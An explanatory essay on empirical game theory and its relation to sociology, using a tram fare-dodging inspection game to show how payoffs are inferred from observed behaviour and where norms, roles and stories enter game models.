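# Building game models from observed behaviour: empirical game theory and sociology

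## The parts of a game model and which of them can be observed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's actions as well as their own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, and economists, biologists and social scientists have used it since. Theorists usually write down what each person wants and calculate what each should then do. Empirical game theorists instead start with a record of what people did and look for the wants, beliefs or rules of thumb that would explain it.

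### The parts of a game

In the technical sense, a game is a model of a situation in which, unlike in an ordinary decision, each side has to consider how the other is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. If the only dangers are falling rocks and snakes, the fugitive can count how often rocks fall and pick the safest bridge. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the count is not enough, because the pursuer can follow the same reasoning and wait at that bridge.

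To specify a game, the modeller names the players, who may be people, firms or states, and lists the actions open to each. The modeller also specifies what each player knows when choosing. Timing matters only through this information. If two firms plan advertising campaigns months apart but neither knows the other's plan, the modeller treats them as choosing simultaneously. Each player also has beliefs about what the others will do. For every combination of actions, each player has a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome, whether or not money is involved.

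Payoffs are the most misunderstood part of a game model, because people take them to measure selfishness. They can stand for anything a player cares about. The encyclopedia gives the example of two saints, each wishing only to feed the hungry children of her own city. They face the same prisoner's dilemma as two criminals would, because each does best by pressing her own cause, but both causes suffer when both saints do so. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes depend on chance, because a player then has to weigh a small certain loss against a large uncertain one. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so adding 2 to all of one player's payoffs, or doubling them all, gives that player no reason to act differently.

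A mixed strategy is a plan that picks each action with a set probability. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. The condition has a compact form, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give along these lines. Write σᵢ* for player i's strategy, mixed or not, σ₋ᵢ* for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff, averaged over chance. Then for every player i and every action sᵢ open to that player,

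uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*).

An equilibrium need not be fair, or good for anyone. The condition says only that nobody can do better by acting alone.

### The fare dodger and the ticket inspector

On a tram line without barriers, a passenger either pays a fare of 2 or dodges it. An inspector either checks the passenger or does not. Checking takes time and effort, which lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. A dodger whom the inspector catches pays 20. The inspector values catching a dodger at 5, which might reflect a bonus, a supervisor's approval or plain satisfaction. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Each cell of the table lists the passenger's payoff first.

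| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger pays** | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Passenger dodges** | −20, 4 | 0, 0 |

No single cell is an equilibrium. If the inspector always checks, the passenger does better by paying. If the passenger always pays, checking wastes 1, so the inspector stops. The passenger then dodges the fare, which makes checking worthwhile again. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and a player will mix only when both actions are equally good for that player.

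Let p be the probability of a check. Paying costs the passenger 2. Dodging costs 20 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 20p. The passenger always dodges if 20p is below 2 and always pays if it is above 2. The passenger is willing to mix only if 20p = 2, so p = 0.1.

Let q be the probability that the passenger dodges. Not checking gives the inspector 0. Checking costs 1 and brings in 5 with probability q, so it gives 5q − 1 on average. The inspector is willing to mix only if 5q = 1, so q = 0.2. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 10% of the time and the passenger dodges 20% of the time. The passenger averages −2 from either action and the inspector averages 0, so neither can gain by changing alone.

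Oddly, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the fine rises to 40, the inspection rate falls to 5%, but dodging stays at 20% because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed. The sociologists Rauhut and Junker (2009) give the general formulas in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The crime rate equals the cost of inspecting divided by the reward for a catch, here 1/5. The inspection rate equals the gain from the crime divided by the punishment, which is 2/20 with the original fine.

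*Revisiting the foundations of fare evasion research* argues that economic models of fare evasion included the effect of inspection on evasion but overlooked the effect of evasion on inspection. In a model with only the first effect, a higher fine should reduce evasion.

The 20% can also be read in more than one way. Each passenger may dodge one trip in five, or a fifth of passengers may always dodge while the rest always pay. An inspector who cannot tell the passengers apart faces the same odds in both cases, so the calculation does not distinguish between them, though a sociologist probably would want to.

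*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses the same situation for Munich's transport association, but treats the association itself as the inspector, so that each catch is worth the whole fine. With the numbers above, the predicted dodging rate would be 5%, although the fare, the fine and the cost of a check are the same as before. The inspection rate is still the fare divided by the fine, and Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly fit this, but does not give them. The model also implies that fines exactly cover the cost of inspecting, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often passengers travel.

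### What an outside observer can see

Suppose that a researcher doesn't have the table, only the operator's records and a seat on the tram. Some actions are visible, since inspectors can log how many passengers they check and how many of those lack a ticket. But the log misses any dodger who spots the inspector and gets off, and it doesn't show whether a passenger without a ticket chose to dodge the fare. The US National Academies, in a research report on measuring and managing fare evasion, separate passengers with no ticket from those with an invalid ticket and those who forgot theirs. Sound Transit, an operator in the Seattle area, sorted the reasons that passengers gave for having no proof of payment. Of these passengers, 22% said they had forgotten to tap a fare card, 14% said their card had not worked, and only 1% said that they could have paid but had decided to take a chance. Passengers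 have good reason not to admit to taking a chance, so the true share is presumably higher. Still, a researcher who counts everyone without a ticket as a dodger will include people who are not playing the game in the table, such as those who left a pass at home.

Many of the circumstances can be observed too, including the fare, the fine, the hour and how crowded the tram is. But the payoffs can't be read from the prices, because we don't see how much a given passenger minds paying the fare of 2, or how much embarrassment a fine brings on top of the 20. The inspector's payoff of 5 can't be observed either. Predictions can depend heavily on such a number. In Avenhaus's version of the game, a different guess about the value of a catch moved predicted dodging from 20% to 5%.

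Beliefs are just as hard to observe. A poster may announce the fine, but passengers usually have to guess the inspection rate. A passenger who guesses 5% expects dodging to cost 1 and should dodge. One who guesses 15% expects it to cost 3 and should pay. A passenger who guesses 5% but would feel as bad about dodging as about losing 2 will also pay, and both payers will have the same entry in the log.

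Sometimes the researcher is unsure even which actions to list. The fare-evasion report includes passengers who pay for a shorter trip than they make and passengers who travel on somebody else's pass. Others may stand by the door, ready to leave. If the model's only actions are "pay" and "dodge", the researcher has to classify all of these passengers under one or the other.

What the researcher cannot see, the players sometimes can. A standard example is the decision of two firms whether to enter a market, which de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, uses throughout his survey. A firm that stays out earns 0. If firm i enters, its profit is

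xᵢβᵢ + Δᵢyⱼ + uᵢ.

Here xᵢ stands for circumstances the researcher can measure, and βᵢ for their effect on profit. The term yⱼ is 1 if the rival enters and 0 if it does not, so Δᵢ is the effect of the rival's presence. The last term, uᵢ, is everything about the firm's profit that the researcher does not observe. In a study of airlines by Ciliberto and Tamer, the market is a route between two airports, and the measured circumstances include population, income and the distance to the airline's nearest hub. In one version of the model, both airlines know both values of u. In another, each airline has private information, meaning something about its own payoff that the other players do not observe. The choice of version can change what the researcher can estimate and how.

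Game theorists can leave payoffs as assumptions while they are exploring a model. In an application, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, payoffs should rest on sound empirical evidence, so the researcher faces an inverse problem, working back from observed choices to the payoffs that could have produced them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) poses this as the question of whether one can infer what agents want by observing only how they act. In the tram example, the researcher sees checks on 10% of trips and dodging on 20%, and assumes equilibrium. If a check costs 1, the dodging rate implies that a catch is worth 1/0.2 = 5 to the inspector. The inspection rate implies that getting caught is ten times as bad for the passenger as paying the fare. Each side's behaviour thus reveals the other side's payoffs. Researchers often make the task easier by restricting the form that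 payoffs can take. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), for instance, treats each payoff as a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, which leaves only the weights to find. Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid, because many different payoffs are compatible with the same choices. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium.

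### Several practices under one name

Researchers use "empirical game theory" and similar phrases for several kinds of work, and the main difference lies in the data.

Econometricians estimate games from field records. Bajari, Hong and Nekipelov (2013), in *Game Theory and Econometrics*, argue that because a game model's predictions often depend delicately on details that researchers cannot agree on in advance, it is better to let the data show which payoffs best explain behaviour. They call this "reverse-engineering" the payoffs. The records hold choices and circumstances, such as which airlines serve a route or, in an early study by Bjorn and Vuong that de Paula describes, whether a husband and a wife each take part in the labour force. The main attraction of such data is that the people in them lived with the consequences of their choices. However, the records do not include payoffs, and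 researchers did not vary the conditions. Interviews can supply some of the missing information. Barabino, Salis and Useli, in *A modified model to curb fare evasion and enforce compliance*, fitted a model of the most profitable level of inspection to an Italian operator's data from 98 days of checks and 3,659 interviews on board.

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the money payoffs and so knows them exactly. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the inspection game at the University of Leipzig. Each person kept the role of potential thief or inspector for 30 rounds, in groups that changed at random every round. A theft brought the thief 5 points. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, the theft rate should have been 50% under both punishments,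 while the inspection rate should have been 83% under the light punishment and 20% under the heavy one. Inspections did fall under the heavy punishment, though by less than the theory predicts, and thefts fell too. A field researcher who saw the same pattern might attribute the mismatch to a wrong estimate of the punishment. In this experiment the punishment was known, so the remaining explanations are how people reason or something they care about besides points. However, people stealing points in a laboratory may not behave like passengers on the way to work.

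Computer scientists also derive games from simulators, a practice that Wellman and colleagues survey under the name empirical game-theoretic analysis. The modeller runs, say, a simulated auction with different combinations of bidding strategies and estimates the payoff table from the results. "Empirical" refers to the methods, such as sampling and machine learning, rather than deduction from a written-down game. Computing time is the main limit on how much payoff data the modeller can collect, but the table alone does not show what people would do.

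### Norms, ties and the order of work

The ticket table leaves out social norms and embeddedness, which sociologists would look for immediately. A social norm is a group's shared view of what one ought to do in a situation, for instance that decent people pay their fare. Embeddedness means that an interaction takes place within lasting relationships and networks of acquaintances, as when the inspector and the passengers live in the same small town.

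The order of work matters because where norms and social ties belong in a model depends on what the researcher has already settled. The researcher first establishes who is playing, what they can do and what they know. The next step is to work out what the available data could reveal, even in unlimited quantity. For example, more ticket checks cannot separate fear of the fine from a sense of duty if both produce the same records. Estimation makes sense only after that. The researcher then adds norms and social ties to a bare model to see what each contributes. The last step is to test the result, preferably on behaviour that was not used in the estimate. If the model fails the test, the researcher may well have to return to the first step. If play has not settled near an equilibrium and there is no sign that people are still learning, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises concluding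 that the analyst has modelled the situation wrongly, most likely by mistaking the players' payoffs, available strategies or information.

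## Why connect game models with data, and where sociology comes in

Small changes in the description of a game can greatly alter its predictions. *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* (Rasmusen, 1992) gives an example from American football. The attacking team either passes or runs, and the defending team prepares for one or the other. A pass gains 5 yards against a defence prepared for a run and loses 5 against one prepared for a pass. A run gains 1 yard against a defence prepared for a pass and loses 1 against one prepared for a run. If the payoffs are yards, the attackers pass one time in six in equilibrium.

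Rasmusen, an economist, then supposes that the attackers are already ahead, so they care more about losing ground than gaining it. With payoffs guessed on that basis, they pass 4 times in 15. Next, he supposes that the attacking captain is jealous of the players who catch the passes, so each pass reduces the captain's satisfaction by 1. If the defence knows about the jealousy, the captain still passes 4 times in 15 and only the defence behaves differently. If the defence thinks there is an even chance that the captain isn't jealous, the jealous captain never passes. The predicted share of passes ranges from 0 to 27%, even though the physical situation is the same throughout.

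A detailed enough record of play could help to choose between these assumptions. Suppose half of all captains are jealous. The model then implies that captains across the league pass 4 times in 15 on average, whether or not defences can tell which captains are jealous. If defences can tell, every captain passes at that rate. If they can't, jealous captains never pass and the others pass 8 times in 15. Separate counts for each captain would distinguish the two cases, but a league total would not.

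Rasmusen defends this sensitivity, arguing that some details that look minor ought to matter because otherwise we could learn only the obvious from a theory. But the modeller then has to describe the situation carefully, and careful people may still disagree. This is why Bajari and colleagues prefer to estimate the payoffs from data. The econometrician writes each player's payoff as a function of the other players' actions and of outside circumstances, using either a formula with unknown coefficients or something less restrictive.

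Bajari and colleagues add that theory often gives little guidance on which equilibrium to expect when a game has several. If a small town can support only one pharmacy, it is an equilibrium for firm A to enter and firm B to stay out, and the reverse is also an equilibrium. The payoffs alone don't determine which firm enters, but a researcher can observe which one did. De Paula warns that ignoring multiple equilibria can lead researchers to misspecify the model. Having several equilibria need not prevent estimation, however, and in certain cases it helps to determine the payoffs. Repeated dealings make the problem worse. The sociologist Michael Hechter objected that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and Rasmusen concedes the point. If play continues without end, constant cooperation and constant betrayal can both be equilibria.

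### Sociologists and game theory

Sociologists took an interest in game theory early on. In *Current Research in the Sociology of Conflict* (1953), a survey for UNESCO, Jessie Bernard reported that much of the research on group conflict traced it to tensions within individuals, such as prejudice and frustration. Researchers who took this view saw conflict as essentially irrational, and their remedies resembled medical treatment. Bernard thought that groups often fight simply because they want incompatible things. Research on reaching agreement was of limited use in such cases, because it assumed that the parties wanted to agree and lacked only the technique.

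She proposed game theory as a better basis for the sociology of conflict, and developed the argument in an article the following year. Game theorists need only assume that each opponent is trying to do as well as possible, even at the other's expense, not that opponents want to injure each other.

Bernard also saw that the main obstacle was finding the payoffs. In a parlour game, the rules or the players fix them. Nobody has written them down for a conflict between nations, and finding them for every combination of strategies would be, in her words, a "monumental research task". She thought sociologists could not apply the theory until somebody had done this work. Researchers in the econometric programme reverse this order by assuming that the theory describes how people play and using it to find the payoffs. This makes the task more manageable, but the accuracy of the payoffs depends on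 that assumption.

The early enthusiasm did not last. The economist Thomas Schelling hoped that *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, would help turn game theorists towards practical applications in sociology, law and other fields. In a preface written twenty years later, he judged that hope mistaken (Schelling, 1980). Game theory remained marginal even among sociologists who favour rational-choice explanations, according to *Unfulfilled Promise*, a history of the relationship between game theory and sociology.

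Part of the reason may be the idea of equilibrium. Abell (2003), in *On the prospects for a unified social science*, suggests that this most divides economists from sociologists. Economists nearly always begin by showing how individual choices would lead to a steady state, while sociologists tend to think that innovations disturb social life before it can settle. But Abell, a sociologist, points out that much empirical sociology also assumes a steady state without saying so. The disagreement matters for estimation. If dodging is still rising because passengers have just found a way of warning each other about inspectors, payoffs calculated from this month's rate will be wrong.

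Abell also complains that sociologists rarely distinguish between responding to fixed circumstances and anticipating how other people will respond. A tram passenger, as one among thousands, can reasonably treat a 10% chance of inspection as fixed, even though fare dodging by all the passengers helped to produce that rate. A researcher who also treats the rate as fixed can explain one passenger's choice, but will wrongly predict what happens when the operator changes the fine.

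Some sociologists want to rebuild game theory for their own field rather than borrow it. Richard Swedberg's *Sociology and game theory* (2001) puts the relationship between the two fields in historical perspective. In *Game Theory and Sociology* (2003), Swedberg and Augier considered what a distinctly sociological game theory might look like, with both the theory and its methods developed for sociological problems from the start. They examined how the landmarks of game theory, from von Neumann and Morgenstern to Robert Axelrod's work on the evolution of cooperation, handle social interaction and relate to empirical reality. They concluded that a sociological game theory should cover a broad range of interactions and stay much closer to empirical reality, using it for both inspiration and verification.

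Researchers usually collect data to verify a game model. They can also use data for inspiration, by observing people before deciding which game to write down, much as Erving Goffman did in his studies of everyday encounters. On the tram, a researcher might notice that regular passengers warn each other about inspectors. The two-player table doesn't include that action, so checking the table against ticket records would not suggest it.

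### How closely a model should fit

Not every game theorist wants models to fit data. Ariel Rubinstein compares economic models to fables. A fable leaves out most of life to make a point, and readers don't reject it for being unrealistic. The prisoner's dilemma began somewhat similarly. In Rasmusen's account, game theorists at RAND in the early 1950s were puzzling over a two-by-two table that gave perverse results. Albert Tucker attached a story to the numbers for a talk to psychologists, and the story gave a deeper understanding than the mathematics alone.

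The fare-dodging game can also serve as a fable, reminding people who think only about passengers that inspectors respond to incentives too. That lesson is useful even if no real tram line has a dodging rate of 20%. But an operator considering a higher fine needs to know roughly how many passengers would change their behaviour, and for that the model has to fit the data.

Rational-choice sociologists want their models to fit the data, but differ over how much to assume about people's motives. Hechter and Kanazawa (1997), in *Sociological Rational Choice Theory*, distinguish "thin" models from "thick" ones. A thin model leaves open what people want and requires only that their preferences are stable and consistent. For instance, someone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. A thick model specifies the motives in advance. Wealth is the most common choice because people can exchange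 it for many other things.

A thick model of this kind can work even though some people care most about Mozart and others about horse racing. In a large group, such individual tastes may cancel out, leaving the common motive to determine the total, but not if they lean in one direction. Hechter and Kanazawa acknowledge that their own approach has weaknesses, since thin models can be made to fit nearly any behaviour after the event and thick models are often wrong.

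Parenthood in industrial societies is an example. Children now cost their parents more than they bring in, so people who cared only about wealth wouldn't have any. Hechter and Kanazawa, with Debra Friedman, proposed that people have children to reduce uncertainty in their lives. This implies that people with more uncertain lives, or with fewer other ways of reducing uncertainty, are more likely to become parents, so the theory can be tested on more than the fact it was meant to explain. Hechter and Kanazawa report that the first empirical test largely supported it. Yamaguchi and Ferguson took a similar approach to family size. They assumed that parents value having children of both sexes, and predicted that couples with two boys or two girls would be more likely to have a third child than couples with one of each. Census data supported this prediction.

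Estimation allows for a model between thin and thick. The researcher lists the motives that might matter, as in a thick model, but estimates their relative strength from behaviour. Hechter and Kanazawa mention early work of this kind by Logan, who used matching models to measure people's values without asking them.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that the rational player of game theory is a sociopath, with no existing values or relationships to defend. He added that a situation can be a prisoner's dilemma in one culture but not in another. *In Defense of Game Theory*, by the game theorists Rasmusen and Harsanyi (1992), replies to Wildavsky and other critics in the same journal issue. Rasmusen accepts the point about the prisoner's dilemma but sees no conflict with game theory, because payoffs are values. If people in some culture prefer confessing to lying, their payoffs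 are different, so they are playing a different game.

However, Rasmusen suspects that incentives explain some of what looks like culture. Suppose that Smith is deciding whether to buy a computer from Jones, who could sell a broken one. Smith may buy because Jones has a boss who punishes fraud, because the law enforces warranties, or because they work in the same university department and Jones would lose a good reputation. Without any such protection, Smith refuses. An observer might call Smith trusting in one setting and fatalistic in another, even though Smith's tastes are the same in both. Data on people who move to a place with better enforcement could help separate the two explanations. If they soon start to buy, differences in incentives probably explain more than differences in taste.

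If norms and institutions matter this much, economists may have more to learn from sociologists than from psychologists. Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, argues that economists are already moving towards sociology. His main reason is that psychologists usually try to keep social influences out of the laboratory to isolate processes inside the individual, while many experimental economists expose different groups of participants to different influences and estimate the size of each effect. Economists also increasingly use models of social networks, which are the closest thing sociologists have to a common modelling tool.

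Ross sees the same divide in research on norms. Some economists derive norms from individual preferences for things like equality. Others treat a norm as a convention that a society has inherited, which people can follow or break at some loss to themselves. Ross considers the second approach closer to sociology.

As evidence, Ross cites a study by Truc of where behavioural economists publish and what they cite. Since the 1980s, their publications in psychology journals and citations of them have fallen considerably, while their publications in and citations of other social sciences and the humanities have risen from a low base. This fits Ross's thesis but is only weak evidence about sociology, because the growing category includes many other disciplines. Ross calls his portraits of the disciplines fables, alluding to Rubinstein, and does not expect to convert sceptics. He also describes a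 technical barrier. Players in a standard game keep the same payoffs throughout, whereas sociologists see people as temporary occupants of roles that determine what they can do. For example, an inspector becomes a passenger when taking the tram home after work.

### Whether fitted payoffs can explain anything

If researchers may choose payoffs to fit behaviour, perhaps they can explain any behaviour at all, in which case they have explained nothing. The economist John Sutton (1990) made this worry the title of an article on industrial economics, *Explaining everything, explaining nothing?*

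The worry is justified for a single record of play. In the tram game's equilibrium, the dodging rate equals the cost of a check divided by the value of a catch. If a check costs 1 and 35% of passengers dodge, a catch must be worth about 2.9 to the inspector. If 60% dodge, it must be worth about 1.7. The researcher can adjust the penalty in the same way to match any inspection rate. Because two payoffs can be adjusted to match two rates, a single record cannot show that the model is wrong.

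A game model can fail if the same payoffs have to fit several conditions. Suppose fare dodging is 20% when the fine is 20, and the operator then doubles the fine. If a catch is still worth 5 to the inspector, dodging should stay at 20% while inspections fall by half. If dodging falls to 16% instead, a catch must now be worth 6.25, so no single value fits both periods.

A defender of the model could say that the higher fine made each catch more satisfying, but would have to specify by how much. If the value of a catch rises in proportion to the fine, as in Avenhaus's version of the game, dodging should have fallen to 10%. The defender could choose another rule that gives exactly 16%, but that rule would also have to predict the dodging rate at a third fine. The equilibrium model failed a test of this kind in Rauhut and Junker's experiment, where thefts fell under the heavier punishment.

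The objection is more serious for models that allow for errors. People don't always choose the best action, so many researchers use a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and each allows for the others' errors. Researchers usually model the errors by adding a random amount to the payoff of each action. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if researchers are free to choose how the random amounts are distributed, the model can match any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. This is true even if the researcher knows the payoffs exactly and the random amounts must average zero and be independent across actions.

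The tram game shows how the trick works. Suppose inspectors check 5% of trips. Dodging then costs 1 on average and paying costs 2, yet 80% of passengers pay. To explain this, the researcher adds 1.5 to the payoff from paying on 80% of trips and subtracts 6 on the rest. These amounts average zero, so the average payoff from paying doesn't change. But on 80% of trips, paying now costs 0.5, which is less than dodging. Other amounts would have fitted a payment rate of 30% or 99% just as well.

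Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game is uninformative without strong restrictions on the errors, however many times people play it. They recommend restricting how the errors can vary across related games. Suppose the fare rises to 3, while the inspection rate and the random amounts stay the same. Paying now costs at least 1.5 on every trip and dodging still costs 1, so every passenger should dodge. If most keep paying, the model with the contrived errors has predicted wrongly.

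In practice, most researchers assume a standard distribution, which leaves them much less freedom. Haile and colleagues note that this can rule out a great deal when each player has three or more actions, though perhaps not much in a symmetric game with two actions. Researchers have also relaxed their assumptions when the fit was poor. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that assuming the same level of error for both players did not fit their data, and proposed a separate level for each. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey fitted another game by adding risk aversion. These changes may well be correct, since people differ and many dislike risk. But each one makes the model more flexible, so a good fit to the same data is weaker evidence for it.

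Researchers can also concentrate on predictions that do not depend on the details of the model. In a later book, Sutton argued that some predictions hold under any reasonable specification, and used these to look for regularities across twenty food and drink markets in six countries. This approach avoids much of the arbitrariness, but it cannot answer questions whose answers depend on those details.

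### What the two fields can offer each other

To test one set of payoffs under several conditions, the researcher has to find conditions that differ in a known way, and sociologists can help most with this. For example, two tram lines with different fines also differ in another way if passengers on only one line know each other and would be ashamed to be caught. Somebody who has spent time on both lines would probably notice this, but an analyst with only the ticket records might attribute the whole difference in fare evasion to the fine.

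Sociologists may also be able to explain why people settle on one equilibrium when several are possible. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling interprets the sociological concept of a role partly in these terms. Others expect certain behaviour from a person, who knows that they expect it, and everyone's expectations converge. A person can be stuck in a role simply because it is the only one everybody can identify without discussing it. An analyst could not identify that role from payoffs alone, but might be able to with knowledge of the group's history and customs.

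In return, sociologists can gain a way to measure the strength of the motives they describe. Sociologists may learn from interviews that passengers care about both the fine and the shame of dodging the fare, but not how much each matters. If a researcher can estimate that dodging feels as bad to a typical passenger as losing 1.50, they can calculate how many people would start to dodge if the fare rose. If the calculation turned out to be wrong, the sociologist would still have learned something that the interviews could not show.

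## Establishing which game people are playing

Before estimating a game, the researcher has to list the actors, the options they see, the order of moves, what each actor knows, who can change the rules, and where the game begins and ends. A mistake in the list rarely stops the calculation, but the estimates then measure the wrong thing, so it helps to know how each kind of mistake shows up later.

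### A checklist

Someone belongs on the list of actors if their choices respond to what the others do. Duty rosters and employment contracts can show whether ticket inspectors decide for themselves when to check. If a supervisor fixes checks at 10% of trips a year in advance, the inspectors aren't players, and the value of 5 that the researcher calculated for a catch isn't anyone's actual payoff. A model that treats them as players will fail when the fine doubles to 40. It predicts that inspections will halve, but they stay at 10%, so dodging now costs 4 on average and passengers start to pay.

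The researcher also has to decide whether to count an organisation as one player or many. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1991) examines when it is legitimate to treat a coalition or a looser group as a single player, given that real people could not cope with the complexity of a game with many players. Minutes of internal meetings are useful evidence for this decision. If a union's branches ignore its leaders, a model that treats the union as one player will make the union's behaviour look inconsistent.

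The options in the model should be the ones the actors see, which observation and interviews reveal better than official rules do. Suppose that half of all dodgers spot the inspector and get off in time. Dodging then costs only 10 times the inspection rate on average, so passengers are willing to mix paying and dodging when inspectors check 20% of trips. A researcher who doesn't know that passengers can get off will calculate that being caught feels like losing 2/0.2 = 10, and conclude that passengers care about only half of the fine.

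Time-stamped records help researchers work out the order of moves. If passengers can see inspectors at the stop before deciding whether to buy a ticket, they pay when inspectors are there and dodge the fare when they are not. Inspectors will then catch almost nobody, while ticket sales fall well short of the number of passengers. What people know is harder to establish, and the researcher may have to ask passengers how often they expect a check. If the researcher wrongly assumes that passengers know the true rate of checks, the estimated payoffs may jump after a publicity campaign, even though the fare and fine have not changed.

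Statutes, contracts and council minutes show who can change the rules, and sometimes why they changed them. For example, an operator may raise the fine for fare dodging because dodging has increased. High fines will then appear alongside high dodging, and a researcher who treats the fine as set outside the game could conclude that fines encourage dodging.

A researcher can find where a game begins and ends by checking how long its consequences last. For example, a transport operator might keep a register of fare dodgers and prosecute anyone caught three times. A model of single trips leaves this out, because in it yesterday's fine has no effect on today's choice. If passengers pay more often after a fine, either the game covers several trips or they are still learning how common checks are.

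### Reconstructing the game from rules and roles

Much of this evidence is hard to get. In *Games Real Actors Play* (2018, first published in 1997), Scharpf explains that researchers have to infer what people perceive and prefer from interviews, memoirs and documents, which are unreliable. He adds that if perceptions and preferences varied freely from person to person, researchers could do little more than write a separate history of each case.

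Scharpf argues that they do not vary freely, because people usually act in roles. A role comes with responsibilities, powers and resources for particular purposes. Self-interest may explain why somebody takes a job, but it explains little of what they do in it unless we also know the rules of the job.

Players have the same difficulty as the researcher, since they cannot read each other's minds either. In the first of his two papers called *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1989) points out that players and researchers can both rely on the expectations that institutions and norms create. Game theory therefore requires less information than its critics suppose. Players who still do not know each other's payoffs can choose cautiously, or build trustworthy communication over repeated dealings in what he calls a "truth game".

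Scharpf (2000), in *Institutions in Comparative Policy Research*, shows that a researcher can use formal rules to identify which options are permitted. Belgian governments, for example, routinely set wages in the 1980s and 1990s, but a German government cannot because the constitution protects collective bargaining. Rules also determine who takes part, whether participants decide by voting, negotiation or command, and what they stand to gain. As a working hypothesis, the researcher assumes that the actors see the situation correctly and pursue their organisation's interest. Scharpf expects predictions made this way to be wrong often, but they guide the search for other causes.

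His own study of the 1970s compared Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany. All four suffered the same oil-price shock and had governments that wanted full employment and shared a Keynesian view of the economy. Because the countries had so much in common, he could trace differences in their policies to how the unions were organised and how independent the central bank was.

But rules do not determine what people want. British institutions were the same in 1979 as in 1978, yet a new government with different convictions changed policy radically. In the Netherlands, a coalition kept to unpopular spending cuts although it was practically certain to lose the 1994 election. Scharpf therefore aims only for what the sociologist James Coleman called "sometimes true theories", which hold under particular institutions. The tram operator's rulebook is likewise a good place to start. If it tells inspectors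 to check everyone in a carriage, the researcher can begin by assuming that they do, then watch a few shifts to test the assumption.

### How a story connects a table to a case

Researchers still have to translate rules and roles into a payoff table or a game tree. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, argue that a story connects the two. They distinguish the mathematics of game theory, which has no empirical content, from a game model, which consists of a formal structure, such as a payoff table, and a story that explains what the structure's symbols stand for.

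Their main example is Rousseau's stag hunt. Rousseau described a hunting party that can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them will chase a hare that comes within reach. The economists Fudenberg and Tirole turned this into a textbook game in which two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they split its value of 4 and get 2 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

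According to Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer, the textbook stag hunt changes Rousseau's story in three ways, though Fudenberg and Tirole described the changes as filling in a few details. The textbook version states that a hunter prefers half a stag to a hare, which Rousseau only implied. It leaves out reputation, future hunts and the chance that hunters see each other move. It also deliberately distorts the situation by reducing the hunting party to two.

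The last change matters a lot. If each hunter stays at their post with probability 0.9, a hunter with one companion can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from staying, more than a hare is worth. In a party of ten, all nine others have to stay, which happens only 39% of the time. Even if each share were still worth 2, staying would yield less than 0.8 on average. Rousseau assumed the hunt would break down, and with a large party he may well have been right.

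The story also helps the researcher decide how to solve the game. Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If the store reasons backwards from the last town, it should never start a price war, because fighting costs more than sharing the market. Selten admitted that he would fight the first few competitors anyway to look tough, and he expected this to deter later ones. A researcher who insisted on the backwards reasoning would have to conclude that any store that starts a price war profits from the fight itself. To tell whether a store is fighting for that profit or to look tough, we need to know about its managers and what their competitors think of them.

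Game theorists often write the payoff table first and invent the story afterwards, so a plausible story is not evidence that the table fits the situation. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer suggest that simplifications are often justified when the players see the situation in the same simplified way, which fieldworkers can check.

### Sociological theories of games

Some sociologists have built theories of games around stories, and *Paradigm Shift in Game Theory* (2018) presents two of them. In Erving Goffman's account of strategic interaction, people try to control the impressions they give while working out what others are hiding. Goffman was especially interested in concealment and fabrication, as practised by con artists. Players differ in how well they read other people and in what he called gameworthiness, the ability to put feelings aside while assessing a situation and carrying out a plan.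 They also mix strategy with ritual.

Some of these skills can be estimated. Suppose that inspectors pick passengers at random on some days and by their own judgement on others. If 20% of the passengers they check on the random days have no ticket, and 35% on the other days, the difference measures how well the inspectors can pick out a dodger. It would not show what gave the dodgers away, which a follower of Goffman would probably want to know first. *Paradigm Shift in Game Theory* defends the approach on similar grounds, arguing that deception and communication never fitted naturally into the language of classical game theory.

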